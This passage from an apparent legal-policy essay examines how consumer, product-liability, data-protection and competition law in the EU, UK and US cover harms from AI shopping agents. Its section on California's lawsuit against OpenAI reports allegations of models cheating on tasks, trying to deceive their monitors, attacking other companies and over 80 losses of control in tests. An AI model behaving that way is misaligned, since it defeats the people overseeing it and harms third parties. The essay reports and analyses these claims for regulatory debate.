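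Consumer law helps more when the agent buys than when it sells. EU shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, so Anna could return most things her agent ordered by mistake. She couldn't use that right to cancel a sale to a private buyer. She might have a claim against the agent provider, because EU rules on digital services require a service to perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, she can have the service fixed, get a price reduction or end the contract. Compensation for the lost 360 euros depends mostly on national law.

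The EU's new Product Liability Directive may cover some of the harms that these three laws miss. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they weren't careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

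But the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss and breaches of privacy. Anna could claim if the agent wiped her family photographs, but not if it sold her bicycle too cheaply or gave away her address. The directive also leaves out free software that volunteers supply outside any business, so nobody would be liable under it for the agent on her laptop. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

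The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gap. The Commission's preparatory work has focused on manipulative interfaces, addictive design, subscription traps and unfair personalisation. Those concerns would apply fairly well to an agent that steers Anna towards a subscription she doesn't need, but poorly to one that misjudges a price without manipulating her.

These laws give Anna rights after a bad sale, and regulators such as the US FTC can also act against unfair practices. None of these laws requires the agent provider to estimate beforehand how often its agent will lose people's money, so the DSA's consumer-protection category, though uncertain, has no real substitute for ordinary transactions.

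### Leaked addresses

In the EU and the UK, data protection law mostly covers agent harms that involve personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no user threshold or list of covered services. It applies to any organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, and the UK has kept a very similar law. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly where it involves new technology. Using an agent to read inboxes and write to strangers would usually require one.

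The company behind Anna's standalone assistant therefore has to consider, before launch, whether a stranger could trick the assistant into revealing where she lives. If the company finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator. Platform law often leaves this duty with the marketplace, but here it falls on the company that can fix the problem. The duty also protects the buyer's telephone number, even though the buyer never agreed to deal with an agent.

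Anna herself has no such duties, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. According to Recital 18, the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for those activities. After a leak, a company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and victims can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

A GDPR assessment is harder for outsiders to scrutinize than a DSA one. The company doesn't have to publish it or pay an independent auditor to check it every year, and researchers have no special right to the underlying data. The GDPR also doesn't protect business secrets such as a manufacturer's price list. In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, Anna's protection would depend largely on where she lived.

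### Agents that shape a whole market

EU competition law prohibits companies from agreeing to fix prices. It applies to bicycle shops that tell their agents to match one another's prices, just as it would if the shopkeepers had agreed in person. But if each agent independently works out that a high price is profitable, there may be no agreement for an authority to find. The prohibition also doesn't cover private sellers like Anna, because they aren't businesses.

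The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on the largest digital companies, known as gatekeepers. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, argues that the DMA does not cover standalone agents. An agent can compare offers across the web with very little effort from the shopper, so it could replace the marketplace as the point shops must go through to reach customers. The companies that run such agents could then become as powerful as today's platforms.

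The DMA applies only to a closed list of "core platform services". The closest category for a shopping agent is online intermediation, which includes marketplaces and covers services that have contracts with the businesses selling through them. A shopping agent acts only for the consumer. It can order from a shop's website without an agreement between the shop and the agent's provider, so the only contract is between the shop and the customer. Göhsl concludes that the agent fits neither this category nor any other on the list. However, the DMA does cover an agent built into a listed service, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, as part of that service.

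Whether the DMA or the DSA covers an agent depends on how the company packages it. The dividing line is almost the same in both laws, although their aims differ. Göhsl proposes either defining core platform services in general terms or letting the Commission add services to the list, as it can already add certain high-risk uses under the AI Act. Even under a broad general definition, the DMA's other tests for gatekeepers would still exclude small companies.

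Adding agents to the DMA wouldn't require a risk assessment, however. The DMA sets rules for how gatekeepers treat competitors, business customers and users. Those rules would help if one company's agent became so popular that shops had to accept its terms, but they would do little about fifty small agents that gradually settle on the same price.

### Can a lawsuit replace a risk assessment?

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The case rests on two laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights. Neither law requires the case to involve a search engine, illegal content or a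 child's data, so California can challenge a laboratory test that the DSA, the UK Act and COPPA do not cover.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes from the complaint, which describes models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and attack other companies. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a weak defence, since sharing a danger with other labs doesn't make it less serious. But it is a good argument for a general rule, because a court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors.

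The case also shows how hard it is to find out what happened. The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its agents in tests but had told the public about only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". These are one side's claims, but a state that required companies to record every incident from the start would have less need to sue for those records.

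The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each person who relied on a misleading promise, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which may matter more than the penalties.

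The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when lawsuits work better than rules. Lawsuits work well if companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because the threat of paying damages makes companies use that knowledge. They work badly if the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or if victims are unlikely to sue.

Some features of agents favour liability and others favour regulation. OpenAI surely knows more about its models than any regulator, which favours liability. But a seller who loses a few euros won't go to court, and may never learn that an agent was responsible. Even Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI. A small agent provider could also go bankrupt long before compensating everyone its product had harmed.

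Lawsuits and risk assessments also affect each other. California's law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so breaking a duty to assess risks can be grounds for a lawsuit. A written assessment is useful evidence of what a company knew. Companies may write less candidly for that reason, which is a drawback, but a missing or careless assessment can also be evidence. Lawsuits can reveal documents that companies would not volunteer, though they usually begin only after somebody has been hurt.

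### Amend platform law, or leave agents to AI law?

Several of the people who have studied the gaps want platform law to cover more. Lorente and Gardhouse would read the DSA broadly enough to cover more of ChatGPT, Göhsl would amend the DMA, and the UK government is consulting on a new category of AI services under the Online Safety Act. The best argument for this approach is that platform law starts from the people a service affects. CMPF finds that the AI Act's duties fall on developers and largely don't address what happens once content spreads. Hacker and colleagues also prefer the DSA's idea of systemic risk. The DSA also requires audits, published reports and access for researchers, most of which AI law would have to build from scratch.

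Nannini and colleagues supply much of the case for relying on AI law, although they don't oppose changes to platform law. They point out that the AI Act doesn't define "agent" because EU legislators deliberately regulated AI systems in general, so that the law wouldn't need updating for every new design. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. They propose that agent providers follow 12 steps to work through the AI Act and the other EU laws that apply. Graham Smith's criticism of the Online Safety Act also supports relying on AI law, because a law with fundamental flaws is a poor one to extend.

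Supporters of AI law are right that the agent's provider should carry the duty. AI law can apply to the provider directly, wherever the agent goes. A shopping agent isn't a search engine or a place to post things, so regulators have to stretch the definitions in platform law to cover it. Platform law suits the host site, which deals with agents from every maker.

But current AI law wouldn't cover Anna's sale. The AI Act addresses extreme risks from the most advanced models and ordinary risks in a few sensitive fields, so it can miss an agent that wastes money or breaks into an email account. The Commission can add high-risk uses without new legislation only in fields the Act already lists, and online shopping isn't one of them. Anyone who wants to cover these harms without amending platform law would therefore have to amend AI law, by requiring agent providers to assess what their products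 do to other people.
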